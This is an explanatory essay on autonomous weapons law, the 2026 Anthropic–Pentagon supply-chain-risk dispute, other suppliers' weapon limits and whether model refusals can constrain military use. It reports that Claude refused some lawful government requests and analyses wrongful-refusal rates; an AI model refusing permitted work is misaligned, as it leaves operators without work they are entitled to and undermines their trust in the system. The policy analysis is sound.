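The law of war already limits how far in advance an operator can make all the decisions about an attack. Under the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

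Aurel Sari, an international lawyer at the University of Exeter, argues that nobody can fully meet the duty to verify targets when they activate an autonomous weapon. An operator can check what is in the area then, but the weapon may choose its target later.

Suppose the pilot has checked all 12 vehicles inside a box before activating the weapon. Vehicles come and go at random, so that there are always about 12 and each stays for ten minutes on average. The share of vehicles in the box that the pilot has checked after *t* minutes is then e^(−t/10):

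After 5 minutes: e^(−0.5) ≈ 61%.

After 20 minutes: e^(−2) ≈ 14%.

By the end of a 20-minute permission, about six out of seven vehicles in the box would be ones the pilot had never checked.

Permission granted in advance therefore leaves part of the checking for later. An operator with a working link could do it, or the weapon's sensors could check each vehicle against criteria that people had tested beforehand. Lawyers disagree about whether a check by sensors is enough. The duty to verify targets applies to people, but it requires only what is feasible, and people have long used instruments to help them do it.

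One objection to Sari's argument is that ordinary long-range weapons have the same problem. A Tomahawk missile flying at 880 kilometres per hour takes about 68 minutes to travel 1,000 kilometres, and a building can fill with civilians in that time, yet few lawyers would call every such launch unlawful. However, the crew that launches a Tomahawk has chosen a particular building and can investigate it before launch, while a pilot who sends a drone to search for trucks cannot investigate trucks that have not yet arrived.

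The argument therefore matters little for consent to attack one named truck within 60 seconds, but much more for permission to attack a class of vehicles for an hour. By the same reasoning, if an abort link would work and have few drawbacks, a commander who left it switched off would struggle to argue that they had taken every feasible precaution. Under heavy jamming, keeping the link may not be feasible, and the stronger case for legality would then rest on a short time limit and a narrow choice of targets.

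### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic supplied Claude for the Pentagon's classified networks, including for operations against Iran, but would not allow its use for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without people, and that large-scale AI surveillance could threaten privacy, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026).

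The Pentagon argued that commanders had to be certain the software would perform a lawful task when they needed it. According to the court record, Claude refused some government requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. Anthropic had developed a version called Claude Gov to handle more national security work but kept the two restrictions. A later disagreement over a sensitive military operation overseas increased the Pentagon's concern.

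The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets, so Anthropic's restriction on weapons ruled out something the department said it was not doing. The dispute over weapons was largely about who would decide whether the department could start later.

Negotiations broke down in February 2026. Hegseth publicly announced that he was labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk, and four days later, on 3 March, he issued the formal determination, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The government relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged the determination in two courts.

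| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| What counts as a risk | An adversary that may sabotage or maliciously subvert a system | Any person able to deny, disrupt or manipulate the technology's operation |
| Ruling | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September) |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the Pentagon could stop using Claude but could not punish Anthropic for refusing its terms. She permanently blocked the wider measures, including an order for federal agencies to cut ties with the company and a ban on military contractors doing unrelated business with it (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

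The appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it from performing tasks the department considered authorised and necessary. The majority had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but held that the law concerns what a company does, not why (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). It also rejected the claim that the government was retaliating against Anthropic for its public statements on AI safety. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority had stretched the word "manipulate" beyond what Congress intended.

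Much depends on whether a restriction the buyer knows about can count as manipulation. If a supplier changed a model mid-campaign without telling anyone, tests done before the campaign would no longer be a good guide to its behaviour. But if a restriction is written into the contract, the buyer can plan around it or choose another product. The majority's concern about future changes to Claude is therefore easier to understand than the idea that an openly stated limit is itself a threat. Even a written limit can be hard to plan around if the model applies it unpredictably, though, and the refusals in the court record gave the Pentagon some reason to worry about that.

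On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he did not provide the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). MeriTalk reports that seventeen former national security officials supported the company. They argued that the Pentagon had announced its decision before finding reasons for it, and that AI developers would hesitate to build safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to the same label.

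A think tank aligned with Trump sided with the Pentagon, citing Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of advanced AI (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). On 18 November, the government asked the court to refuse a rehearing, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

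Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those three reversals are hard to interpret without knowing how many similar requests the court turned down. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. The ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

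### What other suppliers allow

Google faced a similar choice in 2018, when thousands of its employees signed a letter against its work on Project Maven. The company decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. This limited Google's own involvement for some years, but the Pentagon continued with other contractors, and there is little sign that Google's withdrawal limited what the Pentagon could do. Google removed the ban on weapons from its principles in February 2025.

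OpenAI's usage policy prohibited military use in general until January 2024, when the company adopted narrower rules. In February 2026, OpenAI reached an agreement for classified work with the Pentagon, as its talks with Anthropic collapsed. In its published account of the deal, OpenAI ruled out using its models for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. It also said the models would run only in the cloud, with OpenAI's own safety software, and that cleared OpenAI employees would stay involved.

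The contract wording that OpenAI first published was narrower than that summary. It barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This clause may rule out very little, because the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons that pass its reviews. The Pentagon can also change that policy.

Meta's licence for its Llama models also prohibited military use, but in November 2024 the company made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors. Customers can download these models and run them on their own computers.

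| Supplier | Published limit on weapons | What could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No fully autonomous weapons | The contract and the model's refusals |
| OpenAI (2026 agreement) | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control | The contract, cloud hosting, safety software and staff |
| Google (2018 principles) | No AI for weapons, until 2025 | Declining or ending contracts |
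| Meta (Llama, 2024) | No military use, except by approved governments and contractors | The licence |

### Can a supplier's terms limit a weapon?

Suppose the example aircraft sends pictures to a commercial model to identify the type of vehicle in each one. The model receives the same input whether missile release is set to "after consent" or "unless vetoed", so it can't detect that it is part of an autonomous weapon and refuse on that ground. The supplier may not know either, because its staff would normally have little access to a classified mission. A contract that bans autonomous weapons therefore depends largely on the customer's honesty, or on inspections the customer agrees to.

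Hosting a model only in the cloud creates a firmer limit, because it rules out some uses regardless of anyone's intentions. If jamming cuts an aircraft's link to the model, the model cannot guide the last minute of an attack. But the aircraft could still carry a target list that the model drew up before take-off.

Refusals by the model can work in the moment, but they also stop lawful tasks by mistake. If a model wrongly refuses one lawful request in 200, and a mission involves 60 requests, the chance of at least one wrongful refusal is

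1 − (199/200)⁶⁰ ≈ 26%.

At one wrongful refusal in 10,000, the chance falls to 0.6%. Testing could therefore partly address the Pentagon's concern about reliability. Testers could measure how often a model refuses lawful requests and agree a maximum rate with the supplier before the model enters service.

A supplier that can stop its service entirely has the most power, but would find that power hard to use. If a headquarters uses one model for many tasks, switching it off would stop missile warnings as well as the search for targets. Replacing the model also takes time. The Pentagon was still removing Claude in late September, nearly seven months after the formal designation. A company that discovered one prohibited strike would have to choose between protesting and disabling software that soldiers' lives might depend on.

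In a presidential memorandum of June 2026, the White House sought to remove this power. It told agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that the military depends on "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". It is unclear whether the last phrase applies to the whole list or only to modifications. If it applies to the whole list, the government could still approve a limit in advance, such as a model's consistent refusal to choose a target. If not, even a supplier's power to enforce an agreed limit by stopping the service might be unacceptable.

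Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they may grant exceptions of up to one year. Crowell & Moring reads the termination rule as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Cloud hosting is hard to reconcile with the memorandum, because a company that runs the servers can usually switch them off. The government could run the servers itself, but the supplier would then lose that ability, which is its strongest means of limiting use.

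The memorandum's ban on unapproved changes clearly helps operators. Someone who has learned how a model behaves needs to know when the supplier alters it, just as a crew needs to know when a mode changes. However, a fix for a dangerous fault may have to wait for approval. An emergency procedure could let operators disable the affected function at once while officials review the fix.

### Should companies have that power?

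The first argument against letting suppliers set the limits is accountability. Voters can remove a government, and a commander can face a court-martial, but neither voters nor soldiers chose the executives of an AI company. If every supplier wrote its own rules, a headquarters using five models might have to follow five different definitions of an autonomous weapon. An enemy who learned which tasks a model is built to refuse could exploit those limits.

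Suppliers can reply that they know their product's faults best. Aircraft manufacturers set maximum loads, and nobody considers this interference in military command. Anthropic's claim that its models are not reliable enough to select targets without people also concerns what a product can safely do. The Pentagon could test that claim. If the company warned that a model picks the wrong vehicle once in 50 attempts and independent testers found one error in 5,000, the case for the limit would be much weaker. A result close to one in 50 would justify keeping the limit, whatever the contract allowed.

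The restriction on domestic surveillance needs a different defence, because a more reliable model would make surveillance more effective. It is for legislators and courts to decide how much a government should watch its own citizens, since no test of the software can determine that. A company may still decline to take part, as any business may decline a sale. Judge Lin's ruling protects that choice from some forms of punishment, but the Washington ruling lets the Pentagon exclude the company and bar contractors from using its product in defence work.

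A company's refusal has the most effect when few others can supply the same thing, which is also when the government has most reason to object. The former officials who supported Anthropic pointed out that the Pentagon remained interested in Claude Mythos, a model with advanced cyber capabilities, after labelling the company a risk. When there are several comparable suppliers, a refusal mainly determines who gets the contract, as it did with Maven in 2018. A limit on all suppliers would have to come from the government, through a law or directive that binds the Pentagon whichever model it buys.
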